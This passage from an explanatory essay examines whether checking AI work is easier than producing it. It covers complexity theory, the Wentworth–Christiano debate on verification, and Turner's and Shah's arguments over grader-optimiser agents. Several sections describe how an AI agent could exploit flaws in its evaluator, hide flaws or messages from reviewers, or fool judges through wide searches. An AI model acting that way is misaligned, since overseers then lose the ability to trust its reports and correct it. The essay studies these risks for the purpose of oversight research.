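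Aaronson's *P vs. NP for Dummies* gives several informal versions of the P versus NP question, including whether brute-force search is sometimes essentially the best method. The October result makes a yes answer to that version look doubtful for 3-SAT but leaves the formal question open. It should also make people a little less confident that P ≠ NP, because the main evidence for both conjectures was that many capable people had failed to find faster algorithms. The conjectured gap between finding and checking is now smaller, and its defenders have less reason to trust their sense of its size.

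### A gap with a proof

Matrix multiplication has a much smaller gap, but there is a proof of it. The schoolbook method takes about n³ operations to multiply two square tables of numbers, A and B, each with n rows and n columns. Faster methods lower the exponent. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the lowest possible exponent is exactly 9/4, so multiplying very large matrices takes at least about n²·²⁵ operations. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2. According to Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026), OpenAI had published a method that reaches 9/4 in October, and outside researchers have since proved that result again; the November paper added the matching lower bound.

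Checking a product takes less. Suppose someone claims that AB = C. The computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds devised a test in the 1970s that avoids multiplying A by B:

1. Pick a random list r of n zeros and ones.
2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result, which gives A(Br).
3. Multiply C by r, which gives Cr.
4. Accept the claim if the two lists match, and reject it otherwise.

Multiplying a matrix by a single list takes about n² operations, and the test does this three times. A correct C always passes, because A(Br) equals (AB)r. A wrong C fails at least half the time, because each wrong entry is multiplied by a number in r that has two possible values. Whatever the rest of r contains, the errors in that entry's row can cancel out for at most one of those values, so at least one exposes the error.

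For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but suppose the claimed product C has 51 as its last entry. If r is (0, 1), then A(Br) is (22, 50) while Cr is (22, 51), so the test catches the error. It also catches the error if r is (1, 1). If r is (1, 0) or (0, 0), the faulty column is multiplied by zero and the wrong answer passes.

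For n = 10,000, one pass of the test takes about 10⁸ operations, a tenth of the roughly 10⁹ needed for the fastest possible multiplication, ignoring constant factors. But a single pass may accept a wrong answer half the time. Ten passes with fresh random lists reduce that to one in 1,024, and together take about as many operations as the multiplication. The constants could move the break-even point in either direction. Drawing the entries of r from a million different numbers instead of two avoids most of the repetition. By the same reasoning, at most one value in a million then lets the error go undetected, though the arithmetic involves larger numbers.

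The advantage grows slowly, as the fourth root of n. For matrices with a million rows it is about 32. Had the exponent been 2, as many researchers expected, no gap of this kind would have existed at all. (Compared with the schoolbook method, which takes 10¹² operations at n = 10,000, one pass of the test is about 10,000 times shorter, so in practice the gap depends on which method the producer uses.)

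Freivalds' test also relies on the producer not knowing r in advance. Someone who knows that r will be (1, 0) can fill the second column of C with anything and pass every time. The test is still accurate against honest mistakes and against cheats who have to commit to C before seeing r.

### Wentworth's objection

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that the appeal to P versus NP is close to circular. NP is by definition the class of problems whose solutions are easy to verify. So P ≠ NP would show only that, among problems where checking is easy, checking is easier than solving. It would not show how many of the problems people care about belong to that class.

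His counterexample is about programs that halt, meaning that they eventually stop. Writing one is trivial, but deciding whether a given program halts is impossible in general, as Turing proved in 1936. Suppose a program H could always determine this correctly. One could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code and does the opposite of what H predicts, running forever if H predicts that it will stop and stopping if H predicts that it won't. H would be wrong about D, so H cannot exist.

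Several commenters object that this compares two different tasks. The person writing a program needs only one that halts and can pick an easy one, while the verifier has to handle every program that anyone might submit. Easy programs are also easy to verify, since a program with no loops or recursion will stop. In the familiar examples, "generate" means finding a solution to a problem somebody else has set, but here it means making up any object with a given property.

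The objection is correct, and it narrows what the example shows. But the uneven comparison is often the realistic one. Someone who hires a contractor or asks a language model to write a program doesn't choose which program comes back. They have to check it even if it relies on methods that are familiar only to the producer.

A commenter offers a tidier example using semiprimes, which are numbers made by multiplying two primes. They are easy to produce, as in 89 × 97 = 8,633. Someone who sees only 8,633 has to find its factors to confirm that it is a semiprime, and no known method does this in a reasonable time for numbers with many hundreds of digits. If the producer also supplies 89 and 97, the checker only has to multiply them and confirm that each is prime, and computers can do both quickly even for very large numbers.

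Another comment traces such examples to randomness in how the object was produced. If a simple procedure without randomness produced it, a checker who knows the procedure can rerun it and compare. If the procedure used N random bits, the checker has to search 2ᴺ possibilities, even though production can be fast. The random bits are in effect a witness, and checking is hard only when the producer withholds them.

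A program that halts has a witness too, namely the number of steps it takes to stop. Anyone can check this by running the program for that many steps, though that could take longer than the age of the universe. But no system of checkable proofs can cover every program that runs forever. If one did, a computer could solve the halting problem by running any program while also searching for a proof that it never stops, because eventually either the program would stop or the search would find a proof.

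### Sending back unclear work

Paul Christiano, founder of the AI safety non-profit Alignment Research Center, replied in the comments on *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. He argued that most people believe checking is easy because of everyday experience, with little influence from complexity theory. For example, reviewing a paper takes less work than writing it, investigators often catch fraud with a small fraction of the effort it took to commit, and people can tell that software is useful to them without being able to write it.

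He also thinks Wentworth's example depends on borderline cases. Suppose a customer asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Checking a pile of 6.0000001 inches would require precise instruments and a philosophical discussion about what "tall" means, but the customer can ask for a taller pile instead. Similarly, someone who wants a program that halts might receive one that searches for a contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic, and so halts only if those axioms are inconsistent. They can send it back and ask for another.

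The policy depends on checkers knowing when they are unsure. A commenter on a later essay by Wentworth, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, distinguishes outputs that leave the reviewer unsure from outputs that the reviewer confidently misjudges. Asking again helps only with the first kind. Wentworth similarly answered Christiano that an adversary looks for work that will fool both the verifier and the person who wrote the verifier, so the work won't look borderline.

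Wentworth also questioned the everyday examples. Tasks that are easy to check are the easiest to delegate, and so the most likely to be profitable. People therefore see many successful delegations of checkable work and few of other kinds. The same bias weakens the evidence for Wei's law from AI benchmarks. People also tolerate incomplete checking in everyday life. Wentworth suggested that almost nobody would consider themselves competent to review a paper if missing an error carried the death penalty.

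Christiano answered that under such a rule nobody would be competent to write papers either. He agreed that proving an arbitrary piece of software secure is much harder than writing secure software. But he argued that delegation needs only a meaningful probability of catching bad work.

Whether that is enough depends on how many flaws there are and how much harm one of them can do. Suppose a reviewer picks 1,000 lines at random from a 10,000-line program and examines them perfectly. If a careless author has left 20 one-line bugs scattered through the program, the reviewer has an 88% chance of finding at least one, which is reason enough to send the program back. If a malicious author has planted a single one-line bug, the chance is 10%, or zero if the author knows which lines the reviewer will read. A contractor who plants one such bug in each of 20 programs still has an 88% chance of being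 caught at least once, so occasional checks can deter someone who has a reputation to lose. They offer much less protection when a single undetected flaw would be a disaster. Christiano's standard suits repeated work with limited stakes, whereas Wentworth was thinking of a case where one failure could be final.

### Confirming a flaw that someone else has found

In his other reply, Christiano accepted that a reviewer may never find a well-hidden flaw unaided, because an attacker can put all their effort into one spot while a defender has to cover the whole program. But he argued, much as Leike did with bug reports, that the generation–verification gap then applies a second time, since finding a security hole is hard and confirming a correct report of one is usually easy. He challenged his opponents to produce a vulnerability that remains hard to confirm after someone has pointed it out.

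Wentworth replied that such cases might be common without anyone noticing. If a flaw is very hard to recognise even with an explanation, people who see the explanation won't recognise it as a genuine case, so the shortage of known examples is weak evidence that such cases are rare. He cited the notorious unreliability of juries as a sign that ordinary people often can't tell when one lawyer has correctly exposed an error in the other's case. Another commenter pointed out that juries could instead be unreliable because courts explain the criteria badly or jurors ignore them.

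Christiano made the stronger case in this part of the exchange because he described ways to collect evidence. Researchers can look for flaws that take an hour to confirm, then ten hours, then a hundred, and see how the difficulty grows. They can also study areas where claims can eventually be tested directly. If Alice can't convince anyone that the vulnerability she reported is real, she can break into the system. Christiano had also looked at results from the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers write innocent-looking code that secretly misbehaves, and found the tricks fairly easy for laypeople to recognise once someone had pointed them out. But his informal look at a few human-written programs doesn't tell us much about flaws hidden by a system more capable than any contestant, and Wentworth's point about unnoticed cases applies most strongly where no demonstration like Alice's is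 possible.

### Why allowing any proof makes checking no harder

One commenter on *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* defends the general claim by arguing that P and NP are classes of problems and don't specify what form a proof must take. For a given yes/no problem, the checker can therefore choose any proof system that is sound (it accepts no false "yes") and complete (it has a proof for every true one). Suppose some algorithm finds a proof for every instance that has one and reports failure otherwise. The checker can then switch to a system in which every proof is a blank page, and check it by running the algorithm and accepting if it finds a proof in the old system. Checking in the new system takes no more work than finding a proof in the old one, so checking is never harder than finding when the checker is free to choose the proof system.

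The commenter acknowledges that this much is trivial, since it restates that P is contained in NP. The substantial claim is that for some problems checking a solution is feasible but finding one isn't, whatever proof system one uses. This is again the claim that P ≠ NP.

The argument is valid and doesn't contradict Wentworth's example, because "generation" means a different task in each. The argument compares checking with an algorithm that settles every instance of a fixed problem, and no such algorithm exists for the halting problem. Wentworth compared checking with making up a single instance.

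The claim that checking is never harder than producing also gives a supervisor little help. The blank-page checker redoes the job, so it needs the producer's algorithm and as much computation as the producer used. An engineer who orders code from a more capable system has neither. Even someone who could redo the work would save nothing by delegating it. Checking can still be exactly as hard as producing, as with Wei's sum of two 900-digit numbers, and an evaluator-plus-search system gets its savings from checks that are much easier. Whether language models check better than they produce is a separate question that only measurement can answer.

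### Claims that no flaw exists

A commenter who found Christiano's position puzzling described the remaining problem as a loop in which the AI points out a specific flaw, people fix it, and the AI looks again. Each report is easy to confirm, but the loop never gives the customer good reason to believe that no flaws are left, which is what the customer wanted.

To prove that a program has a flaw, it is enough to show one witness, such as an input that makes the program crash. The claim that it has no flaw is about every possible input. Complexity theorists put claims of this second type in a class called co-NP when a short witness could refute them. The standard example is the claim that a 3-SAT problem has no solution, which a single satisfying assignment would refute but no particular assignment can confirm. Whether such claims always have short proofs of another kind is another open question,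 and most complexity theorists expect the answer to be no. Another comment in the thread applies this to AI plans. Whether a plan is free of dangerous hidden messages looks like a co-NP question, because nothing in a clean plan makes it easy to see that the plan is clean.

Some universal claims have proofs that a machine can check. The lower bound for matrix multiplication covers all possible ways of multiplying matrices, including those nobody has thought of, and OpenAI's paper comes with a Lean proof of the exponent, so nobody had to go through the methods one at a time. By comparison, the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis needed just one algorithm and a proof that it runs as fast as claimed. Someone still has to find a proof of a universal claim, though, and for an arbitrary program or plan there may be no short one.

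A designer can avoid some of this difficulty by restricting what to accept. Most websites that publish comments don't let users write them in raw HTML, the code that web pages consist of, because harmful HTML is hard to tell from harmless HTML. They offer a restricted format in which harmful code is much easier to rule out. A customer can likewise accept only programs that have no unbounded loops, or only programs that come with a proof the customer's checker can follow, and so never has to judge arbitrary programs. These restrictions make the generator's job harder, because its work must be easy to verify as well as correct, and they exclude good solutions that don't fit the format.

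Another approach is to have an opponent look for flaws. Brown-Cohen and colleagues build on an earlier proposal by Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei in which a human judges a debate between two powerful AIs. If one AI claims that a program never crashes, the other tries to name an input that crashes it, and the judge needs to test only that input. In an idealised version with perfect debaters, a judge limited to polynomial time can get correct answers to questions well beyond NP, including the claims in co-NP. But the judge relies on the opponent to find a flaw whenever one exists. If the opponent names no input, the strength of that evidence depends on how thoroughly the opponent searched, and finding flaws is itself a hard generation task.

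Checking is harder when the producer is adversarial. Accidental bugs turn up where people tend to make mistakes, so a reviewer can learn where to look. A producer that benefits from a hidden flaw can put it where the reviewer is least likely to look, like the cheat who knows r in Freivalds' test. The alignment researcher Alex Turner makes a related argument against designs in which the generator knows its grader well.

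### Tasks with no stated criterion

All the mathematics so far assumes that someone has written down what counts as a solution. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth considers cases where nobody has. He says that if he researched a random object in his house, such as his chair, keyboard or refrigerator, he would usually find flaws he hadn't noticed but would have paid to fix. Buyers don't know to look for these flaws, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them. He expects that when people delegate AI safety research to AI systems, the work will likewise have important defects that nobody thinks to look for. Christiano, as Wentworth understands him, believes that checking is easy enough for delegation to work in general, and Wentworth traces most of their other disagreements about AI to this one.

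Commenters were divided about the household goods. One said that anyone who spent enough time on an object would see ways to improve it, so the useful question is how much research that takes. The same person reported that learning more about popular products had mostly revealed good design choices they hadn't appreciated. The essay doesn't include a survey of products that could show which impression is right. Someone replied in the thread that the claim is very testable, but that testing it would take a lot of work because it would require thorough research on many different things.

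A longer comment argues that most real problems are outside NP, and gives choosing a refrigerator as an example. The buyer wants the one that is best by their own long-term values, but has no idea how to write a test for that. Even a mathematical proof that a certain model is best wouldn't help, because the buyer couldn't tell whether its assumptions about their values were right. Another commenter objects that complexity classes don't apply here, because problems technically outside NP are precise questions that may take an enormous amount of computation to check, and choosing a refrigerator isn't yet a precise question. If the buyer could write down a function that scored each model, they could easily solve the problem by scoring them all and taking the best.

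The second commenter is right about the terminology, and the correction makes Wentworth's worry more specific. The obstacle with refrigerators is the missing scoring function, and neither a faster computer nor a proof that P ≠ NP would supply it. Outsourced software is an intermediate case. A customer can ask for a formal proof that code meets a specification, but according to the longer comment, writing the specification is in practice at least as much work as writing the code. AI systems have since made the proofs much easier to write. They can also draft specifications, but someone still has to judge whether a specification describes what the customer wanted. If it omits something important, a proof that the code meets it won't reveal the omission.

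Step 1 therefore fails as a general law, but it holds for a large and useful class of tasks, those with a stated criterion and a witness that the generator can supply with its answer. It also holds fairly well for confirming flaws, at least when someone can demonstrate them. It is weakest for assurances that nothing is wrong, especially from a producer with something to hide. An engineer can often move a task into the class where Step 1 holds by asking for more than the answer, such as the factors along with the semiprime, or the crashing input along with the bug report.

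## The case against building agents that aim at an evaluator's score

Asking for a crashing input along with a bug report makes the checker's work easier, but it doesn't stop a producer from trying to get bad work accepted. In a 2022 series of essays, the first co-written with Garrett Baker, Alex Turner argued that some designs for AI agents deliberately create such a producer. A grader-optimiser, meaning an agent that aims for a high score from an evaluator, has a reason to look for the evaluator's mistakes. Turner doubts that any evaluator of real-world plans could withstand that search by a capable agent. He concludes that developers shouldn't build grader-optimisers, even if checking is normally easier than producing.

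### Wanting diamonds and wanting high grades

Turner's usual example is an AI meant to make as many diamonds as possible. Its actor, a generator with aims of its own, proposes plans, and its grader predicts how many diamonds each plan would produce. The designer trains the actor to want plans that the grader rates highly. If this training works perfectly, the actor wants high predictions, so it has no preference between a plan that yields a million diamonds and one that makes the grader wrongly predict a million. If the second plan is easier to find, or if some misleading plan gets an even higher prediction, the actor takes it.

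Turner illustrates this with a mother whose child has been misbehaving at school. In one version, she makes him care about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard and behaving well, and Turner calls him evaluation-child. In the other, she makes him care about working hard and behaving well, and Turner calls him value-child. The two act alike for a while. But evaluation-child chooses plans by consulting a mental model of his mother, and his behaviour changes as he learns more about her. She has a crush on the gym teacher and unknowingly rates plans a little higher when they involve the teacher, so the boy works slightly less and spends more time near the gym. Much later, when he understands her judgement in detail, he finds that drawing certain scribbles on a blackboard with his head tilted at 63 degrees makes his model of her return 10 million, while honest work gets an 8 or a 9.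 Value-child has no use for the scribbles because they involve no hard work.

Evaluation-child is exploiting the model of his mother in his head, so she never has to see the blackboard. Turner's argument doesn't depend on an agent breaking into the computer that produces its score. The score could come from a mathematical function, or be the rating Albert Einstein would give a plan after thinking about it for a while.

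An agent that aims at an evaluator's score can fail even when the criterion is exactly what people want, such as the number of diamonds, because the agent aims at an estimate of it. In the sorcerer's apprentice story, by contrast, the stated criterion left out keeping the floor dry. Turner expects the same failure with goals as simple as petting dogs or moving a single strawberry. He takes this as a sign that the difficulty comes from the agent's design, since otherwise simple goals should be easier than complicated ones.

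Turner also objects that the design wastes effort. The actor uses computation to try to fool the grader, the grader uses computation to resist, and neither makes diamonds. He quotes a comparison with a toaster whose maker adds a tiny refrigerator to cool the toast.

### The optimiser's curse

Even a search that isn't designed to exploit errors in its estimates tends to favour options that have been overestimated. When someone picks the option with the highest estimate, that estimate is on average too high, and the excess grows with the number of options compared. This effect is called the optimiser's curse. Suppose a funder compares research projects that are all worth 50 points, using estimates whose random errors are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 10 points. The winner's estimate averages about 56 with two projects, 65 with ten and 82 with a thousand, although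 the winner is still worth only 50.

Real options differ in quality, which makes the curse milder. If the projects' true values also vary around 50 with a standard deviation of 10, the highest-rated of ten projects has an average estimate of 72 and an average true value of 61. The highest-rated of a hundred has an average estimate of 85 and an average true value of 68. The funder's disappointment grows from 11 points to 18, but the chosen project also gets better. A funder who knows the size of the errors can correct for them by halving the amount by which each estimate exceeds 50. So the curse by itself is not a reason to compare fewer options.

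Turner worries about rarer and much larger errors. Suppose one plan in a million exploits a flaw in the grader and gets a higher grade than any honest plan. Someone who weighs five plans will almost never see one. A search that draws a million plans at random has a 63% chance of including at least one, and a search that draws ten million has a chance above 99.99%. Halving the lead doesn't help when such a plan gets a grade of 10 million. Turner points out that any such correction relies on assumptions about how errors behave, and a wide enough search tends to find cases where those assumptions are wrong.

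For this reason Turner criticises not only agents that want high grades but also the idealised agent that considers every possible plan and carries out the one with the highest score, a procedure often called argmax. This agent can fool the evaluator without wanting to deceive anyone, because its search includes every plan that would do so. Turner imagines a panel of enhanced humans who spend 5,000 years judging each plan. He argues that some plan would still impair the judges and make them return an enormous score. Wei Dai, a commenter on the essay, replied that he would spend the first 4,999 years improving himself and his AI helpers, and would return an error message if he still couldn't look at the plan safely. Turner answered that this works only if the whole procedure is perfectly robust.

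### Using a grader without wanting the grade

Readers first took Turner to be against all planning that involves grading, so he added a clarification in December 2022. In his definition, an actor is a grader-optimiser only if the grader's output is the main or only quantity it is optimising. Someone who thinks of five things to do with their brother and picks the one that sounds most fun has used a grader, but isn't a grader-optimiser. They would be one if their only goal in life were to find and carry out the plan they would rate as most fun.

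Two stories about a man called Bill show the difference. In one, thieves have taken Bill's diamonds and he is deciding how to get them back. He rates his ideas, and even whether more thinking is worth the time, in order to recover the diamonds. In the other, Bill only wants to believe that he has diamonds, and he studies neuroscience to get better at deluding himself. Only the second Bill is a grader-optimiser. If somebody offered each Bill the plan that his own brain would rate highest out of all possible plans, the first might look at it out of curiosity but would have no special wish to carry it out, while the second would want to carry it out more than anything else.

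The definition also excludes using a grader in training. A developer can watch an agent and give it a reward of +1 whenever it touches a diamond. The reward changes how the agent makes decisions, but the agent doesn't necessarily come to want rewards. Turner doesn't object to using a grader this way, and it is how he would try to make an AI care about diamonds.

Steven Byrnes, another commenter, was at first unconvinced, because he thought human brains choose plans more or less by optimising a grader's output and didn't see how anyone could build a capable AI that did otherwise. In a later comment he separated two claims. The first is that people choose whatever plan comes with a positive feeling, the sense that "this is a good idea". Byrnes considers this almost a tautology, since it amounts to saying that people do what they feel motivated to do. The second is that people think about how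 to get that feeling and do whatever will produce it, which is true of a hedonist but not of people in general. Someone who visits a sick friend because the idea feels right is choosing by the feeling, but their goal is the visit.

An AI's goal can likewise be a part of its world model that represents diamonds, or a part that represents its own evaluator giving a high score. In both cases, it uses its evaluator to choose. Turner replied that he kept looking for a disagreement with Byrnes and didn't really find one. But Byrnes sees clear reasons why an agent that plans with a learned world model might shift from the first kind of goal to the second, though he doesn't consider this inevitable. Anyone who wants to build value-child would have to prevent that shift.

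Turner sketched such an agent in code. It starts with an empty plan, has a generative model suggest five changes, accepts the first change that raises the predicted number of diamonds, and repeats this until no suggestion helps. Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, asked why this wasn't a grader-optimiser, since the only purpose of the suggested changes seemed to be a higher output from the part that evaluates diamonds. The one difference he saw was that an agent that wanted high outputs would consider studying its evaluator for weaknesses, whereas Turner's program would reject that plan because it leads to few diamonds. Even so, Shah said he had no coherent concept of a grader-optimiser that included approval-directed agents (which choose actions an overseer would rate highly) but excluded Turner's program.

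Turner's program is nearly the same loop as the one for packing hexagons, which makes Turner's line hard to apply in practice. To tell which side of it a system falls on, someone has to know what the generator is aiming at as well as how the generator, evaluator and search are arranged.

### Why an easy check may stop being easy

A natural defence of the actor-and-grader design is that if judging plans is easier than making them (the generation–verification gap), developers can improve both parts together and keep the grader ahead of the actor. Turner replies that judging is no longer easier once the actor knows how the grader works and designs plans to exploit its weak points. If a person rates plans by how many diamonds they expect each one to produce, an equally intelligent planner who knows this and cares only about the rating probably won't do best by offering an honest plan for making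 diamonds. Turner sees no reason why this should improve as both sides become more capable, because a more capable actor can also understand the grading procedure better.

In 2022 he was about 95% confident that nobody would train a grader secure against an equally intelligent actor, and about 90% confident even for a grader reasonably smarter than the actor. These are personal estimates, and he offers no experiment to support them.

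The argument is strong for human judges and models trained to imitate them, but much weaker for sound verifiers. Knowing exactly how Lean checks a proof mostly helps a mathematician write correct proofs that pass, apart from the occasional bug in Lean. Freivalds' test for matrix products lies in between, since knowing the method is little help to a cheat who can't predict the random numbers it uses.

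Turner accepts some exceptions. A grader that gives 1 to a single exactly specified sequence of actions and 0 to everything else offers nothing to exploit. He also expects little trouble when the agent has only a few possible actions, though he thinks that even an output of three paragraphs of English leaves enough room for harmful ones. His considered claim, which is narrower than his slogans, is that nobody knows how to design an agent that picks the highest-scoring of all real-world plans so that the chosen plan does what its designers wanted and is one they couldn't have specified themselves. AlphaEvolve's designers wanted its arrangement of 593 spheres and couldn't have specified it, but the arrangement is a list of coordinates, which can be checked completely without predicting what happens in the world.

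### Shah's case for graders

Shah agrees that an agent might trick its evaluator and that developers need to take this seriously. But he objects that Turner compares a grader-optimiser with a flawed grader to a value-child whose values came out right. Any method of building a good agent has to use information from people about what is good to influence which plans the agent prefers, and this can go wrong with either design. The mother might produce almost-value-child, who values doing challenging things that take hard work, so he enrols in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. Trainers who reward an AI for what they think are diamonds might be rewarding pictures of diamonds. Or they might reinforce the thought "this will make pretty, transparent rocks", and the AI might later fill the universe with quartz.

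Turner answered that values don't have to be perfect. One student may care slightly more about grades and another slightly more about learning, and both will probably do well at school. A person who loves candy still loves it if the word "candy" no longer makes them salivate. Two fanatics, one for pink diamonds and one for white, would both end up making diamonds if they became superintelligent. Turner expects that an agent that wants high evaluations of diamonds would not end up making diamonds.

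These examples show that an agent can keep a value even if it loses parts of it or has them in different strengths. Shah's worry is about values that point at something else, such as pictures, which an agent would pursue just as effectively. Byrnes similarly objected that if the programmer and the AI understand "diamonds" differently, the AI will think it has found an excellent way to make diamonds, while the programmer will think it is exploiting a loophole. This conflict seems to disappear from Turner's design only because he leaves out the programmer.

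Shah also rejects the requirement that a grader withstand every possible plan. He argues that it only has to be robust enough that its particular agent can't exploit its remaining errors. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) supports the idea that robustness depends on the attacker. It argues that when helper models assist in training or checking a main system, the likelihood of an exploit depends partly on the main system's ability, including how much computation it can spend looking for one. But an agent's ability can grow after deployment, and a grader that was robust enough in the laboratory might then no longer be. Shah replies that a good grader would reject any plan that makes the agent much more intelligent without improving the grader to match. He adds that value-child isn't safe here either, because many people would probably harm themselves if they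 could edit their own brains.

Graders can also use information beyond the finished plan. Suppose an agent proposes to synthesise a certain DNA sequence and release it in a pond. A grader that sees only this proposal has little chance of telling whether it is harmless. An agent that judges its own plans can tell more easily, because it has access to its reasons for choosing the sequence. Shah suggests giving the grader the reasoning that led to the plan, and perhaps the whole history of the model's training. He acknowledges that using this information well is itself a research problem.

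Shah's most important argument is that instilling values already requires good evaluation. If trainers can't tell a plan that makes diamonds from one that only appears to, they will sometimes reward the wrong plan and so instil the wrong value. Trainers who can reliably tell the difference already have a robust grader. So anyone who can build value-child can also build a grader that evaluation-child can't fool. Shah calls the argument loose and says its weak point is that an evaluation that is 80% of the way there may be enough to instil values, while a grader that an agent is optimising against may have to be more than 99% of the way there.

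Much of the disagreement depends on that difference. Suppose trainers reward 80% of honest plans and, by mistake, 20% of misleading ones, and the agent in training isn't yet trying to mislead them. An honest plan is then four times as likely to be rewarded as a misleading one, so training pushes the agent towards honesty. But a finished agent that wants high grades can search for the misleading plans that trainers would reward and propose only those. This favours Turner, but it assumes that the trainers' mistakes are scattered. If they reward pictures of diamonds every time, training will reliably teach the agent to produce pictures, and Shah's argument holds. Neither offered evidence on which kind of mistake is more common.

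Another participant suggested that both designs need a way to see the reasons behind a model's decisions. Shah agreed that this was a leading candidate and said he would count it as a form of accurate evaluation. The participant then asked why anyone with such a tool would build an agent that wants high grades, and rely on a restraint that must never fail, instead of using the tool to give the agent the right aims. Shah replied that people don't know what they want an AI to want. They may prefer one that follows a process they approve of, such as doing scientific research and nothing else, and he thought value-child's design was poorly suited to this. He expected some third design to be better, but of these two he would choose the grader-optimiser for such tasks.

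In a separate exchange, Turner suggested that he and Shah might disagree about how hard it is to give an agent each kind of motivation. He guessed that Shah would call both "hard", while he himself would call grader-optimisation "very very hard" and values "moderate/hard". Turner's method for instilling a value is to reward a pretrained model for collecting diamonds, though he says important questions about this remain open. Shah describes what a sufficiently robust grader would do but doesn't show how to build one.

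### Whether a wide search repays its dangers

Wei Dai raised a different objection to giving up argmax. He argued that an AI that doesn't search for the highest-scoring plan will lose a fair fight against a competitor's AI that does. Turner thought the opposite was true. An agent that searches every plan has to protect its evaluator from the worst plans its search can produce, so it spends effort on both the attack and the defence. It would do better not to search where those plans are found. Another commenter added that a sensible agent would consider what would happen if it generated plans by exhaustive search, foresee that the winning plan would be one that fools its own evaluator, and choose a different method.

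Dai asked whether such an agent would still be taking the highest-scoring plan among those it hadn't ruled out. Turner said he usually considers at most three plans himself, and that his choices depend mostly on the habits of thought that produce those plans. Dai pointed out that people who think like this still talk themselves into cults and disastrous ideologies. Dai added that an AI as competent as a whole society might have to search as much as a society does, and could come across dangerous ideas about as often. Turner replied that people usually fall for such ideas because somebody else has optimised them to be persuasive, and that a value-driven agent at least isn't looking for ways to fool itself.

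Another participant asked why a wider search wouldn't be worthwhile, since generating and rejecting adversarial plans takes computation but the additional good plans it finds might make up for that. Turner replied that the extra work falls mainly on the designer, who has to harden the grader. He expected the two designs to need about the same computation once a hardened grader exists. He also thought that an agent with values could search just as many sensible plans while leaving out those it expects to mislead it. The participant could not see how such an agent would widen its search without letting adversarial plans in. In a related discussion, a different commenter observed that the plans an agent skips for lack of time won't necessarily be the adversarial ones.

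Whether a wider search is worth the risk depends on how rare adversarial plans are, how many of them a filter catches, and how much damage one could do. As a rough calculation, suppose the quality of plans has a standard deviation of 10 points and the grader is accurate on ordinary plans. The best of five plans is then about 12 points above average, and the best of 10,000 about 39, so the wider search gains 27 points. If one plan in a million is adversarial, 10,000 plans include one about 1% of the time, and a filter that catches 99% of them lets one through in roughly one search out of 10,000. The wider search is then worth it unless a bad plan loses more than about 270,000 points. It would be hard to lose that much when designing a packing or a scheduling rule, but a plan whose failure nobody could reverse might do so.

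All of this assumes that the search finds adversarial plans by chance. If an actor is trying to get past the filter, both the one-in-a-million rate and the 99% catch rate get worse as it learns, so the calculation can't treat either as fixed. Dai's point about competition is therefore strongest for wide searches by generators that don't aim at the score, while Turner's is strongest for agents that do.

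### Best-of-N when nothing wants the score

In the simplest form of best-of-N, the language model answers the question without any information about the evaluator, and the code that picks the highest-scoring answer has no aims. Turner defines grader-optimisation by what motivates an agent, so this doesn't count. But best-of-N still favours answers that the evaluator scores too highly. Cobbe and colleagues' maths system became less accurate when it sampled too many candidate answers, even though its generator wasn't trying to fool the verifier.

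Best-of-N sampling limits the danger in a way that a grader-optimiser doesn't, because it can make any particular answer at most N times as likely as in a single draw. If the language model would produce some disastrous answer once in a billion tries, a system that keeps the best of 10,000 will return it at most once in 100,000 runs, however highly the evaluator rates it. A commenter on Turner's essays made a similar argument about taking the best of 10,000 sampled futures. He concluded that this is safe as long as fooling the evaluator takes more selection than that, but he didn't know how much it would take. For the maths system, a few hundred samples were enough to find wrong answers that scored well, though wrong answers to school problems do little harm.

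Turner briefly considered a similar scheme called quantilising, in which an agent picks at random from the top few per cent of some base distribution of plans. He asked what the base distribution would be, and doubted that the scheme would work if every possible plan were equally likely. A language model's samples are a much better base, because most of them resemble what people have written. Another commenter compared two ways of getting GPT-3, an early large language model, to write a 600-token essay praising a company. He expected sampling to produce a reasonable essay, while searching all possible texts for the highest-scoring one would probably produce the word "good" 600 times.

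Systems can move away from this safer case gradually. If developers train the generator on the answers the evaluator preferred, its samples will lean towards whatever the evaluator scores too highly, and the limit of N no longer applies relative to the original model. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* expects exploits to be more likely when a helper directly provides the main system's training signal, or when the main system is aware of its own situation. It expects fewer when the main system pursues a goal largely independent of the helper's output. Turner would add that training a generator with a score doesn't necessarily make it want the score.

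AlphaEvolve is closer to a grader-optimiser, since its language model receives the scores of earlier programs. An agent is closer still if its instructions are to get the highest possible score on a set of tests and it can read the code of those tests. Those instructions explicitly give it a grader-optimiser's aim, at least for the length of the task.

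## Where models check better than they produce, and where they do not

Researchers have often measured how much an evaluator adds to a language model's performance when nothing is trying to fool it, and their results look contradictory. In some studies models pick out the better of their own answers, and in others they grade worse than they solve. This is partly because the tasks differ. Davidson and colleagues divide the gaps between generating and verifying into three classes. A computational gap exists where working out an answer takes more effort than testing it, as in Sudoku. A factual gap exists where recognising an answer is easier than recalling it, as when picking a name from a list. An aesthetic gap exists where people can appreciate work they could not produce, such as Shakespeare's.

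### Mathematics and logic

Song and colleagues measured the gap as the accuracy gained by filtering. They tested base models, which have learned to predict text but have not been trained further to follow instructions or reason at length. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question and judged each answer once. When the model reasoned in writing before giving a score from 1 to 10, the relative gap (the share of the possible improvement that filtering achieves) grew steadily with the computation used to train the model. The gap in percentage points showed no such trend, presumably because better models make fewer mistakes to filter out.

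They also had models of different sizes check each other's answers to the school problems from Cobbe and colleagues' experiment. When a Qwen2 model with 72 billion parameters filtered the answers of a model with half a billion, accuracy rose by 21.6 points. It rose by 5.3 points when the large model filtered a 7-billion-parameter model's answers, and by 2.3 when it filtered its own. When the smallest model filtered the largest one's answers, accuracy fell by 3.1 points.

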